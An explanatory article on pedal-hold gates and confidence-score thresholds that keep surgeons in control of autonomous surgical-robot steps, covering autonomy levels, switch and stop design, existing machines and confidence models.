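# Held pedals and confidence thresholds for keeping a surgeon in control of autonomous surgical steps

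## What the pedal and the confidence score are for

Surgical robots are motorised arms that hold and move instruments in a patient's body. Most of those in hospitals move only as a surgeon steers them, but some can carry out a step of an operation on their own, such as a row of stitches or a bone cut. The surgeon's hands are idle during such a step, so the surgeon needs another way to control the robot. A pedal-hold gate lets the robot move only while the surgeon keeps a pedal pressed; engineers also call this hold-to-run or dead-man control. A confidence gate lets the robot act alone only while its confidence score, a number its software computes, stays above a threshold. When the score falls below the threshold, the robot stops and the surgeon decides what happens next.

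### Steering a tool and supervising one

Surgical robots are usually teleoperated, meaning that the surgeon controls them from a distance, often only a few steps away. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, lists the parts in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*: a console where the surgeon sits, a bedside cart with three or four hinged arms that carry the camera and instruments, and a separate cart of supporting equipment. The surgeon watches a three-dimensional picture from inside the body and moves hand controls. Software reads each hand movement, may scale it down, calculates how the arm's joints must turn to give the instrument that movement, and drives the motors. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, acknowledge that this conversion is a form of automation, but it is hidden from the surgeon and the robot never moves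 by itself. For the FDA, the word "robot" does not really fit such a device, since a person has to control it directly throughout the surgery.

Moving a surgeon farther from the patient does not make a robot more autonomous. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) describes robots that skilled surgeons were steering by remote control.

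A surgical robot is autonomous when it produces the movement itself, and so far robots do this one subtask at a time. A subtask is a step with a recognisable beginning and end, such as suturing or cutting out tissue. Whole operations are too varied to automate, but Yip and Das consider subtasks far more feasible. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, describes robots that perform a single task with no understanding of the full surgical plan and no ability to change the task partway.

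During an autonomous subtask, the surgeon supervises by giving high-level commands, watching, and stepping in if something goes wrong. If a surgeon who is steering looks away, the tool soon moves badly or stops, but an autonomous robot moves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. In *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026) conclude from the human factors literature that automation may reduce the perceptual and manual workload but increase the work of monitoring and coordination. They want training to prepare surgeons to take back direct control, a skill they don't need when they steer throughout.

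Suppose a robot joins two cut ends of bowel with 20 stitches, moving its needle tip at 5 mm/s. The surgeon has approved the planned row of stitches on a screen and now holds down a pedal while the robot sews. The speed is a round number, but the stitch count is realistic. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) put 118 stitches into five synthetic bowels, about 24 in each, with a target gap of 3 mm between stitches. At 5 mm/s the needle tip crosses that gap in 0.6 seconds, and it travels 5 mm if the surgeon glances away for one second.

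### Levels of autonomy, and where a held pedal falls

Surgical robotics has a standard vocabulary for how much a robot does alone. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels modeled on those for self-driving cars, and the STAR team adopted them.

| Level | Name | What the robot does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements, perhaps scaled down | Steers everything |
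| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or restrains the tool, for example at a boundary set in software | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a specific task, such as a running suture | Starts the task with a discrete command, monitors, intervenes as needed |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Generates plans for a task and executes one | Selects or approves the plan |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor |
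| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing |

Continuous human control distinguishes level 1 from level 2, where the human gives a discrete "go" command and the robot carries out the task.

A held pedal fits neither description exactly. The surgeon in the bowel example gives permission continuously, and can withdraw it at any moment by lifting a foot, but does not control where the needle goes next. After a discrete command, a plain level 2 robot keeps sewing until somebody intervenes, whereas a robot with a held pedal stops when the surgeon releases the pedal. If the surgeon gets up from the console to look at the patient, the plain level 2 robot puts in the next stitch and the other does not. A pedal can also be added at level 3, where the robot draws up the plan and the surgeon approves it, so an assessor cannot tell from the level alone whether a machine has one.

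Experts also disagree about the levels of particular machines. Attanasio and colleagues place commercial surgical robots at level 0. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, use a scale that starts at level 1, where they put machines under continuous surgeon control. The same kind of robot, one that mills bone to a plan, is at level 3 for Lee and colleagues and at level 4 for Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*. Because one operation can contain both steered and unsteered steps, a level describes a task better than it describes a robot or a procedure. Manfredi and colleagues find that existing classifications agree on this point.

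More detailed descriptions of autonomy are more useful to a designer. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, divides autonomy into four functions, which the 2022 article *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises as generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. In the bowel example, the robot generates the row of stitches, the surgeon selects it, and the robot executes it. The surgeon monitors by eye, with a foot on the pedal, and the robot monitors through its confidence score. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, from 2026, recommends that developers report autonomy along several dimensions, because a single label can hide important differences. These include who approves and overrides the robot's actions, and how far the work can proceed without continuous input. A robot with a pedal-hold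 gate can continue without that input only for as long as it takes to stop.

### Two gates, two questions

The system uses the pedal to check whether the surgeon permits this movement now, and the confidence score to check whether the robot can do it.

The robot can have the surgeon's permission for a stitch without being able to place it well, or the reverse. Blood may cover the line of stitches while the surgeon, who has not yet noticed, keeps the pedal down and so permits a stitch the robot is likely to misplace. Or the anaesthetist may ask for a pause when the tissue is in plain view and the score is high, so the surgeon does not want the next stitch placed even though the robot could place it well.

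The two answers also draw on different information. A surgeon knows things that the robot's cameras don't record, such as the patient's history or a change of plan that the team has just agreed. The software can check quantities that the surgeon cannot read off a screen, such as a small mismatch between where the needle is and where it should be. Depending on the system, the confidence score may estimate how likely the next action is to succeed, or measure how closely the present situation resembles the system's training data. These two measures can disagree, since a robot may fail at a familiar stitch or succeed at an unfamiliar one.

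How much a confidence score can add depends on the kind of robot. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic behaviour, which is predictable and adapts only slightly to its surroundings, from autonomous behaviour, in which the system replans after a large change. A robot that mills rigid bone along a fixed path is close to the automatic end, and its engineers can list in advance much of what might go wrong. A running estimate of competence is more useful for a robot that sews bowel, which moves and deforms as the patient breathes, because the robot will meet arrangements of tissue that nobody foresaw.

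### What a pressed pedal can be evidence of

It is tempting to read a good deal into a pressed pedal. An assessor might take it as evidence of any of four things:

- Presence: the surgeon is at the controls.
- Intention: the surgeon wants the robot to carry on.
- Attention: the surgeon is watching the needle and the tissue.
- Understanding: the surgeon grasps what the robot is about to do, and would recognise a mistake in time.

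The switch measures only whether foot pressure is enough to hold the contact closed. The surgeon's presence, intention, attention and understanding have to be inferred from that, and the inference gets weaker in that order. Presence is the safest to infer, although a fallen instrument bag or somebody else's shoe would close the same contact. Pressing the pedal usually indicates intention, at least at the start, but by the twelfth stitch the foot may be down simply because it was down for the eleventh. Attention does not follow at all, because a person can hold a pedal while talking to a nurse. Understanding requires more than attention, since a surgeon may be looking straight at the screen and fail to see that the needle is about to pass through one layer of bowel instead of two.

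A designer can claim only that, if the pedal hardware works, a surgeon who wants to stop the robot can do so by lifting a foot. This is a narrower claim than "the surgeon is in control", because the surgeon must also decide to stop the robot soon enough. That decision depends on attention and understanding, which the pedal does not measure. A confidence gate seems a natural complement to a pedal because it does not rely on the surgeon noticing a problem, but it does rely on the software detecting one.

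The surgeon's permission is also separate from the patient's informed consent. Attanasio and colleagues observe that in surgery the surgeon uses the robot and the robot acts on the patient, who is often sedated, while in rehabilitation robotics the user and the patient are often the same person. A surgical patient therefore has to decide beforehand, after hearing about the risks and alternatives, and cannot withdraw consent during the operation. The FDA advises patients to discuss the risks and benefits of robotically assisted surgery with their doctor, and to ask about the surgeon's training and experience with the device. If nobody told the patient that a robot would place stitches without the surgeon steering it, the surgeon's pressing the pedal does not make up for that. It is still unsettled exactly what patients should be told. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy,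 but surgeons still run the operating room*, notes that a white paper that year from SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, called for clearer standards on informed consent for surgery involving AI.

### Autonomous steps in late 2026

Some autonomous steps have been in ordinary clinical use for years, mostly where the target is rigid or the machine can hold or track it. Gumbs and colleagues give the example of laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. They also cite bone milling for joint implants and radiosurgery, in which a robotic platform delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots in the FDA's records from 2015 to 2023 and put 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none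 higher. The three at level 3 plan and carry out bone milling, prostate biopsy and hair follicle harvesting. One of the four at level 2 removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete. Only 19 of the 49 came with clinical test data, including all three at level 3.

Other steps have been used on patients but have a shorter record. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery*, a 2026 review, describes a dental robot that tracks the patient's small head movements, prepares the site in the jaw and places the implants itself. At least in their marketing, manufacturers are moving in the same direction. In November, Zimmer Biomet (2026), which makes orthopaedic implants and robots, announced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy" as a new technology category.

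Autonomous work on soft tissue, including the 20 stitches in bowel, is still done largely in the laboratory. According to *From the operating room to the cloud*, an article of October 2026, the evidence for autonomous subtasks is still mostly preclinical. Robots can grasp tissue, drive needles and tie knots reliably, mainly in tissue outside the body, with some demonstrations in live animals. In the most ambitious result that Nordqvist reports, a Johns Hopkins system that had learned from videos of surgeons completed a 17-task gallbladder procedure on all eight of the excised organs it attempted, which do not bleed or move as they would in a living patient. Robots that assist a surgeon by doing one job on their own are at a similar stage. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of these robots, about 70% of them on steering the camera.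 Of the 32 studies, 62% used phantoms, which are artificial models of the body, and the rest used simulation or excised tissue.

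## Choosing what a held pedal permits and what its release does

Two robots with pedal-hold gates can behave very differently when the surgeon lifts a foot. One might stop immediately with its needle in the bowel wall, while the other passes the needle through before stopping. They may also differ in how much work a single press covers and in what the surgeon must do to restart them. A designer has to settle these points before choosing a switch, and an assessor has to ask about them, because a specification sheet that lists only a "foot pedal" leaves them all undefined.

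### How much work one press covers

One press of the pedal can permit a whole subtask, one stitch, or one motion within a stitch. If it permits one stitch, the robot stops at the end of that stitch, even if the surgeon is still holding the pedal down, and waits for another press.

Suppose each of the 20 bowel stitches takes 30 seconds and consists of five motions: bringing the needle to the tissue, driving it through, pulling it out, drawing the thread after it and tightening. If one press covers the whole row, the surgeon holds the pedal for ten minutes. One press per stitch makes 20 presses, and one per motion makes 100. If each new press takes two seconds, the surgeon spends 40 seconds pressing with one press per stitch and more than three minutes with one per motion.

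With one long press, the surgeon can stop the robot at any time but never has to decide to go on. If each stitch needs its own press, the surgeon has to make that decision 20 times, each time with a finished stitch to look at. Requiring 100 presses wouldn't necessarily be better than 20, because someone who presses a pedal every six seconds will probably fall into a rhythm and hardly be deciding any more.

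The position of the needle is a stronger reason to choose the stitch. Between stitches, the needle is out of the tissue and the thread is slack, so the robot can wait for as long as the surgeon likes. If the robot waits between two motions of the same stitch, the needle may be halfway through the bowel wall while the surgeon answers a question from the anaesthetist. A designer should therefore end each permission at a point in the subtask where waiting does no harm.

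By the same reasoning, the natural unit for bone is a single cut. In a total knee replacement, the surgeon usually makes five flat cuts on the thigh bone and one on the shin bone, and the blade is clear of the bone between cuts. One press per cut makes six presses, which is a small burden.

A press should also cover only the plan that the surgeon saw. Suppose the software moves the eleventh stitch by 2 mm to avoid a fold in the tissue while the surgeon's foot is down. If the surgeon approved a tolerance of that size along with the plan, the robot can reasonably continue. A change beyond the approved tolerance should end the permission.

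### What the robot does when the foot lifts

A robot's safe state is the condition it enters when permission ends. No single condition is safe for every tool in every position. The robot can freeze, withdraw the tool, cut the tool's power, or finish a short motion that would be dangerous to interrupt. It can combine some of these actions because the arm and the tool usually have separate motors.

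IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop that can describe part of what releasing a pedal does. In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to its motors immediately. In category 1, it brakes with its motors, then cuts their power once it has stopped. In category 2, it brakes the same way but leaves the motors powered so that they can hold their position. A robot with a bone saw might make a category 2 stop with its arm and a category 0 stop with its saw. If the arm also lost power and had no brakes, it would sag under its own weight with the blade still in the knee.

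Freezing the arm and stopping the blade suits a saw that is clear of soft tissue. Bone is rigid, so a stationary blade in a half-finished slot doesn't cut or tear anything, and the surgeon can take a minute to think. The blade has to stop because if only the arm freezes, the saw keeps rubbing and heating the bone, and it will cut somewhere new if the leg shifts. Major blood vessels run behind the knee, and if the tip of the blade has already passed through the back of the bone, a movement of the leg could press the vessels against the teeth even with the motor off. The surgeon may then want the blade withdrawn.

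A needle halfway through bowel is a harder case. The robot freezes, but the bowel keeps moving with every breath, a dozen or so times a minute. A rigid arm holds the needle at a fixed point in the room, so the tissue drags against it and the hole may stretch or tear. Stiffness helps make a robot accurate, but it makes this problem worse. Zimmer Biomet's *ROSA Robotics* (2021), a white paper on the company's knee, brain and spine robots, says the arm can carry a payload of 88 N, about the weight of 9 kg, without losing accuracy. ROSA does not sew, but a sewing arm that stiff would not give way to a loop of bowel.

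A designer can make the freeze less rigid by letting the arm yield to small forces while roughly keeping its place, or can hold the needle still relative to the tissue instead of the room. ROSA's tracking system does something similar for bone during normal use, moving the arm with the patient to keep the instruments aligned with the plan. But an arm that follows the patient keeps moving after the surgeon has lifted a foot to stop it. When a manufacturer states that its robot "holds still" on release, an assessor should therefore ask what it holds still relative to.

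If the robot withdraws the tool when the pedal is released, it is moving after the surgeon has revoked permission, and someone's finger may be in the way. A curved needle can back out along the arc by which it entered, but only if the tissue hasn't shifted and no second instrument is holding the tip. Backing out also leaves a hole in the bowel with no thread to close it. A saw blade can usually slide straight back out of its slot, so withdrawal is a much better option for bone than for bowel.

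The remaining choice is to finish the motion after the pedal is released. Suppose the needle's path through the tissue is 10 mm long and the surgeon's foot comes off the pedal when the needle is halfway through. At 5 mm/s, the needle takes another second to come out on the far side. If the foot merely slipped, finishing is harmless and avoids leaving the needle stuck in the tissue. If the surgeon released the pedal because the needle was heading for a blood vessel, the injury happens during that second.

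The software cannot distinguish between these two releases, so a designer should prefer the response that leaves the most options open, which for the needle is a soft freeze. The screen can then offer the surgeon a choice between finishing the bite and backing out, each needing a new press. Finishing automatically is defensible only when stopping would be worse than finishing, whatever the reason for the release. Even then, the designer should cap the distance, time and force, and provide a separate stop button that overrides the automatic finish. The surgeon should also know about this behavior beforehand, because someone who expects the needle to stop when they lift their foot may reasonably conclude that the pedal has failed if it travels another 5 mm.

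Even in a freeze, the tool always travels some distance between when a fault appears and when the tool comes to a stop. The designer has to add any deliberate "finishing" movement to this stopping distance.

### Starting again after a stop

A robot can stop even when the surgeon hasn't released the pedal. Suppose an optical tracker, a camera that follows markers fixed to the leg, is guiding a saw as it cuts bone. A nurse blocks the camera's view, and the robot stops. The surgeon looks up but keeps a foot on the pedal. When the nurse steps back, the markers are visible again and every condition for cutting is met. If the software checks only whether the pedal is down before resuming, the saw restarts while the surgeon is looking at the nurse.

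To prevent this, the software should require a fresh press after any stop, meaning that the pedal goes from up to down after the cause of the stop has cleared. A surgeon whose robot has stopped may well pump the pedal to see whether it responds, and a press made while the camera was blocked should not count once the view comes back. The same rule should apply when the team switches the robot on, changes an instrument or moves to another step of the plan. If the pedal is already down at that moment, the robot should wait until the surgeon releases it and presses it again.

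Requiring a fresh press will annoy surgeons if the robot stops for trivial reasons. Switch contacts bounce, and a foot shifting its weight can open them for a few milliseconds. Engineers usually ignore gaps shorter than a set time, but this filter also delays the response to every real release by that time. At 5 mm/s, a 50-millisecond filter adds 0.25 mm of needle travel, which is probably acceptable. A half-second filter would add 2.5 mm, nearly the 3 mm gap between two stitches, so a designer who needs one that long would do better to fix the pedal.

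The robot also has to resume in the right place. A saw should not start while its teeth are pressed against bone, because the blade can catch and jerk. The arm may have to back off slightly, let the blade reach speed and then advance. A suturing robot has to measure the tissue again, because the planned entry point may have moved during the pause. The surgeon should see the updated movement before pressing the pedal again. Otherwise, they would be approving it based on what they saw before the stop.

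### The switch under the foot

The first requirement for a held pedal is a momentary switch, which springs back when the foot lifts. A latching switch, like the button on a desk lamp, stays on after one press until somebody presses it again, so the robot would carry on if the surgeon collapsed or walked away. Software can make a momentary switch behave like a latching one by treating each press as a command to switch between on and off, so an assessor needs to check the software as well as the hardware.

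Most pedals have two positions, up and down, but the enabling switch on an industrial robot's hand-held controller has three. Technicians hold this controller when they work close to the robot, which can move only while they keep the switch in the middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go. It also stops if the technician squeezes hard, because a frightened person may clench a fist instead of opening it. ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, calls for such a switch on hand-held controllers, and IEC 60947-5-8 covers how the switches are built. IEC 60204-1 adds that relaxing the hand from the fully squeezed position to the middle must not enable the machine again until the person has first let go completely.

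A surgeon who sees a needle going wrong might stamp on the pedal as easily as lift off it, and on a two-position pedal a stamp permits the step to continue. Manufacturers sell three-position foot switches for industry, but it is less clear whether one would suit a ten-minute row of stitches. *Development of an Intuitive Foot-Machine Interface for Robotic Surgery* (Huang, 2018) acknowledges that the foot is less accurate than the hand, and lists average ankle ranges of about 41° for pointing the toes down and 25° for pulling them up. That leaves room for a middle position, but the surgeon would have to hold a foot there without resting its full weight, and a tired leg would cause unintended stops. A wide middle zone with firm resistance at its lower edge would help. Requiring one press per stitch would also let the surgeon rest between stitches, so the choice of switch depends partly on how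 much each press permits.

ISO 10218-1 does not apply to surgical robots, so a designer can leave out the third position without violating it. The designer's risk analysis must still address the possibility that a startled surgeon will stamp on the pedal. Surgical robots are covered by a separate standard, IEC 80601-2-77, which builds on IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment.

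That general standard requires a foot pedal to survive a load of 1,350 N, roughly a 138 kg person standing on it, for one minute. The pedal must not create an unacceptable risk if it is accidentally left in an abnormal position, such as upside down. Where liquids are likely, including in operating rooms, it must withstand strong jets of water. The standard for electrosurgical equipment, which cuts and seals tissue with electric current, also requires that activating the foot switch take at least 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water, applied over an area of 625 mm² anywhere on the pedal. A lighter pedal would be more comfortable, but a trailing cable or a shoe brushing past would also activate it.

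A pedal that meets these requirements still shouldn't rely on a single contact. If the contact's metal surfaces weld together, the circuit stays closed and the robot keeps moving after the surgeon releases the pedal. The usual defence is to fit two contacts, one that closes when the surgeon presses the pedal and one that opens.

| Contact A (closes on a press) | Contact B (opens on a press) | What the software should conclude |
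|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | Pedal down |
| Open | Closed | Pedal up |
| Closed | Closed | Fault: stop |
| Open | Open | Fault: stop |

If contact A welds shut, both contacts are closed when the surgeon lifts the foot, which cannot happen in a healthy pedal. Comparing the contacts also catches a broken wire, which looks the same as an open contact. The two contacts never change at the same instant, so the software has to allow a brief mismatch before it declares a fault. The robot should still stop during the mismatch, and the software should use the extra time only to determine whether to lock the robot out.

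Two contacts can't detect a pedal that is stuck down. If a swab jams under the hinge or the spring breaks, both contacts correctly register the pedal as down, just as they would if the surgeon were still pressing it. The software can only check for a jam by requiring the pedal to come up from time to time. If one press covers the whole row, a pedal that jams in the first minute could go undetected for nine more, unless the surgeon tries to stop. If each stitch needs its own press, the robot waits at the end of the stitch for the pedal to come up, so a jam keeps it from starting the next one. The jam could still prevent the surgeon from stopping the robot during that stitch, so the surgeon also needs a stop control that does not share the pedal's hinge, cable or software.

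### Accidental presses and neighbouring pedals

A surgeon often works with several pedals. Electrosurgical units commonly have two, one for cutting and one for sealing, and a console for a teleoperated robot has others for moving the camera or repositioning the hand controls. When van Veelen and colleagues surveyed laparoscopic surgeons in 2003, most said that they sometimes lost contact with the pedal or pressed the wrong one. Surgeons' recollections cannot establish a rate per operation, and equipment has changed since then, but the survey is reason enough to design for wrong presses rather than treat them as freak events.

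With a pedal-hold gate, these slips have different consequences. Losing contact stops the robot, which is only a nuisance unless the safe state is poorly chosen, when it becomes dangerous. Pressing the robot's pedal by mistake starts an unwanted movement. Less obviously, a surgeon with a foot on each of two pedals can lift the wrong foot and believe the robot is stopping.

A guard over the pedal, usually a hood that the toe slides under, keeps falling objects and stray feet off it. The guard makes the pedal slower to reach, and an ill-fitting one can catch the top of a shoe as the foot lifts, so the team should try it in the overshoes they wear. The pedal that lets a robot move should feel different from the other pedals and sit apart from them, because a surgeon looking into a console cannot see the floor.

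*Pedal Control For Robotic Surgical Systems* (Peine, Farlow and Pierce, 2020), a patent application for the surgical instrument maker Covidien, proposes a more elaborate solution. The design is for tools that a surgeon steers, but much of it would transfer to autonomous movement. The surgeon first pairs the pedal with one of two hand controllers by squeezing and releasing that controller's trigger. After that, the tool operates only when the processor receives signals from the pedal and the paired trigger at the same time, so accidentally stepping on the pedal does nothing by itself. The pairing can also lapse if the surgeon doesn't use the trigger for a set period, between about 15 seconds and two minutes.

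The protection is weaker than it appears, because Peine and colleagues let the surgeon hold the pedal down and operate the tool repeatedly with the trigger, or hold the trigger and tap the pedal. A surgeon who habitually rests a foot on the pedal therefore controls the tool with the trigger alone. Workers defeated a similar protection on industrial presses, which needed both hands on buttons, by tying one button down. For its stricter types of two-hand control, the standard ISO 13851 requires the operator to release both buttons before the machine can start again. A surgical designer could borrow that rule and require the surgeon to release both the pedal and the trigger between stitches.

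Their application also describes ways to tell the surgeon whether the pedal is live. A light on the pedal can be red when nothing is paired and green when something is, or show an arrow for the left or right hand. Since the surgeon may not be looking down, a motor-driven pin can also stop the pedal partway when no tool is available. If the pairing ends while the pedal is down, the pin in one version pushes up from below and lifts the surgeon's foot. In another version, the pin cannot engage once the pedal is past the locking point, so the surgeon feels nothing. The version that lifts the foot is more useful for an autonomous robot, since the surgeon would feel that permission had ended. The designer would have to make sure that a jammed pin could not hold the pedal down.

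The application also covers restarting after the surgeon presses a switch to reposition a hand controller. Pressing the switch can unpair the pedal, and when the surgeon releases the switch, the pedal may either pair again automatically or wait for another squeeze of the trigger. Automatic pairing saves effort when a surgeon is steering, but on a robot that moves by itself, it would restore permission without anyone asking for it.

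### Pedals on existing machines

Camera holders, the motorised arms that hold the camera during keyhole surgery, are the easiest machines to stop well. Some follow the surgeon's head. Huang describes one type that uses an infrared transmitter on the surgeon's head to steer the camera up, down and sideways, and to zoom. Surgeons also turn their heads to talk to people, so some of these systems need a button or pedal to separate commands from casual movement. Huang also mentions an experimental gaze-controlled system with a pedal for the same purpose. EndoAssist, a head-controlled holder, moves the camera only while the surgeon presses the pedal and keeps it in place on release. Freezing is close to ideal here because the camera is not cutting or piercing anything and the surgeon next wants a steady picture.

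ROSA's arm can drive itself to a planned position, or the surgeon can push it by hand, with software confining it to a line, a plane or a pivot point where the task needs it. Zimmer Biomet calls the pedal a "vigilance device" and explains that the user can control the arm only while the pedal is active. Releasing the pedal therefore ends both kinds of movement, and the natural safe state is an arm that stays still. That works well for an arm that positions and holds a guide. On the knee version, the surgeon cuts bone through the guide with a separate hand-held saw, so releasing the pedal does not stop the blade.

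ROSA also has safeguards that don't depend on the pedal. A sensor stops the arm when it hits an obstacle with more than a set force, and the user can adjust the arm's speed to the task. The collision stop shows why the restart rule matters. If the arm stops against a surgeon's elbow with the pedal still down, it should not start moving again as soon as the elbow moves.

In the AquaBeam, the waterjet system for removing prostate tissue, the pedal controls the energy more than the position. The surgeon marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, and the machine moves a high-pressure jet of saline along that contour while the surgeon holds the pedal down. Lifting the foot pauses the jet. The nozzle stays inside the patient but cannot cut without water pressure, so a pause is much less awkward than it is with a needle. A pause does not stop bleeding that the jet has already caused, and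 the surgeon still has to decide how long to wait.

The Monogram knee robot shows how a pedal can control more functions as a machine becomes more autonomous. Monogram Technologies, which Zimmer Biomet has since bought, developed the robot, and the FDA cleared a semi-autonomous version in March 2025. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, hosts a copy of the clearance documents. The robot's arm carries a sagittal saw, whose flat blade swings rapidly from side to side. The surgeon runs the saw by using a force-based hand trigger and the foot pedal together. The surgeon also uses the pedal to move the saw towards or away from the patient along a straight path, within boundaries set for each cut. The surgeon can also pull the saw away by hand.

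If the saw needs both the pedal and the trigger, as that description implies, lifting the foot should stop the blade. The arm suspends the saw and keeps it aligned, so it will probably freeze in place with the blade stopped, and the surgeon can pull the saw straight back. This is close to the safe state that suits bone. An assessor should still confirm this on the machine with the blade partway through a cut, and check separately whether releasing the trigger with the pedal down has the same effect.

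Surgeons also use the pedal on this version to step through the stages of the software and to record points on the bone when they match it to the scan. Using one pedal for everything removes the risk of pressing the wrong pedal, but it creates another risk, because the same press can mean "next screen" at one moment and "advance the saw" at another. The hand trigger reduces this second risk for the blade, because pressing the pedal alone should not start it.

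The autonomous version relies more heavily on the pedal. Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot* describes it as having "cutting operated by foot pedal". If the surgeon's hands are off the saw, the hand trigger can no longer serve as a second signal, so only the pedal permits cutting. The faults of a single pedal then matter much more than they do on the cleared version. The description implies that cutting stops when the pedal is released, but it doesn't specify whether the arm then holds the blade in the slot or backs it out, or whether pressing the pedal again resumes the same cut.

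Surgeons have begun using this version on patients. India's medical regulator approved a trial on 29 April 2025, according to BONEZONE's *Monogram Marks First Autonomous Saw-Based Robotic Knee Replacement*, and the study began that July, according to ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet completes acquisition of Monogram Technologies*. MedTech Dive reported that the first operation took place at a hospital in Ahmedabad and that the trial covers 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. Monogram's founder called the first operation "flawless", but the founder has an interest in the product and was describing a single case.

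In February, Zimmer Biomet (2026) still listed the autonomous version as in clinical trials and called it "surgeon-guided". The category the company introduced in November, "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", uses the same phrase. The FDA has cleared only the semi-autonomous version, which ORTHOWORLD expected to reach the market with Zimmer Biomet's implants by early 2027.

Even a successful trial may reveal little about the pedal. At six cuts per knee, 102 operations include 612 cuts. If surgeons release the pedal in the middle of one cut in a hundred, the trial will include about six such releases, and perhaps none with the blade near the back of the knee. Engineers can test more releases than that in a morning on artificial bone, by releasing the pedal at chosen depths and measuring where the blade stops.

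## Getting a confidence score from the robot

No sensor can measure the quality of the next stitch the way a switch detects a foot on a pedal, so engineers compute a confidence score from things they can measure. The measurements they choose determine which faults can lower the score. Research groups have computed such scores from the robot's past performance, from disagreement among several copies of its software, and from how reliably its cameras are tracking the instruments. A designer could display any of these scores as a number between 0 and 1, but 0.9 would mean something different for each.

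### Past performance

The most direct approach is to test the robot and record the results. If it has closely followed a clearly visible line in nearly every trial, it gets a high confidence score the next time the line is clear.

The STAR team tried this on cutting before it reported the bowel stitching described earlier. In *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018), the robot used an electrosurgical tool to cut flat patterns in samples of pig fat while blood hid part of the pattern. The team measured how closely the robot followed the pattern by itself and how closely it did with a person steering. From these measurements, the team built a confidence model for the robot, another for the human, and an allocation function that uses the two confidences to divide control between them.

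Carroll reports in *Tag-team Robot Surgery*, a University of Maryland article from April 2019, that the robot was steadier and more accurate than a surgeon on circles and straight lines. But when there was a lot of blood, the robot couldn't work out where to cut, while a surgeon could rely on judgment and experience.

Shared-control systems commonly divide the work with a weighted sum:

shared command = r × robot's command + (1 − r) × surgeon's command

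Here r is the robot's share. At r = 1 the robot steers alone, and at r = 0 the surgeon does. In the team's later patent, Saeidi, Krieger and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based robotically-assisted surgery system*, describe software that generates automatic commands in parallel with the operator's manual ones and calculates the allocation from an error model for each. A simple allocation function, for illustration, would be:

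r = surgeon's expected error ÷ (surgeon's expected error + robot's expected error)

Suppose on a clear line the robot's expected error is 0.5 mm and the surgeon's is 1 mm. The robot's share is then 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. If blood raises the robot's expected error to 2 mm and the surgeon's to 1.2 mm, the robot's share drops to 1.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 0.38.

On the pig fat, sharing control improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% over purely manual control and reduced the operator's work time to 44% of the manual figure. The time saving is much more impressive than the accuracy gain. Both results come from cutting a flat pattern in tissue outside the body, which is much easier than operating on living bowel.

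A performance model can account only for conditions that its makers tested and that the software can recognise during the operation. If the team measured errors with and without blood, the score can fall when blood appears, provided that the software can tell how much of the line is hidden. Smoke from the tool might spoil the robot's aim just as badly without changing the score. The surgeon's model has the same limitation, because it describes how people performed in the trials, and the surgeon at the controls may be more skilled or more tired than they were.

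The division of control also can't show when neither the robot nor the surgeon should be cutting, which a confidence gate needs to detect. The formula only compares their expected errors, so if conditions become so bad that both errors triple, to 6 mm and 3.6 mm, the robot's share is still 0.38. To build a gate from the same measurements, a designer should ignore the surgeon's error and compare the robot's expected error with a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 mm, the robot could proceed on the clear line but would have to stop on the bloody one.

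A weighted sum also passes part of the robot's error on to the tool. If the surgeon steers toward the correct point but the robot aims 2 mm to the left of it, a robot share of 0.38 pulls the tool about 0.75 mm to the left. The surgeon can correct this with their hands on the controls, which they can't do during an autonomous subtask, so a gate has to either fully allow the robot's motion or block it.

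*Human-Robot Shared Control for Surgical Robot Based on Context-Aware Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2022) uses the same kind of weighted sum but sets the weights by the stage of the work instead of by measured errors. The robot can move by itself while it relocates the tools, because that needs little precision, and the system blends the two sets of commands when the operation seems to be passing from one stage to another. The number here is the software's confidence about which stage it is in, so it can be high even when the robot is driving a needle badly.

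### Disagreement among models

Some researchers look instead for a score that falls when the robot encounters something its makers never tested. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and measurement noise, such as small tremors in the tissue or a slightly inaccurate joint sensor, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the system has learned. A robot trained only on healthy bowel has epistemic uncertainty about scarred bowel, which training on examples of scarred bowel would reduce.

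If the tissue is trembling, the robot might wait for a pause in the patient's breathing and try again. Waiting won't help if the tissue is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so in that case the surgeon should take over.

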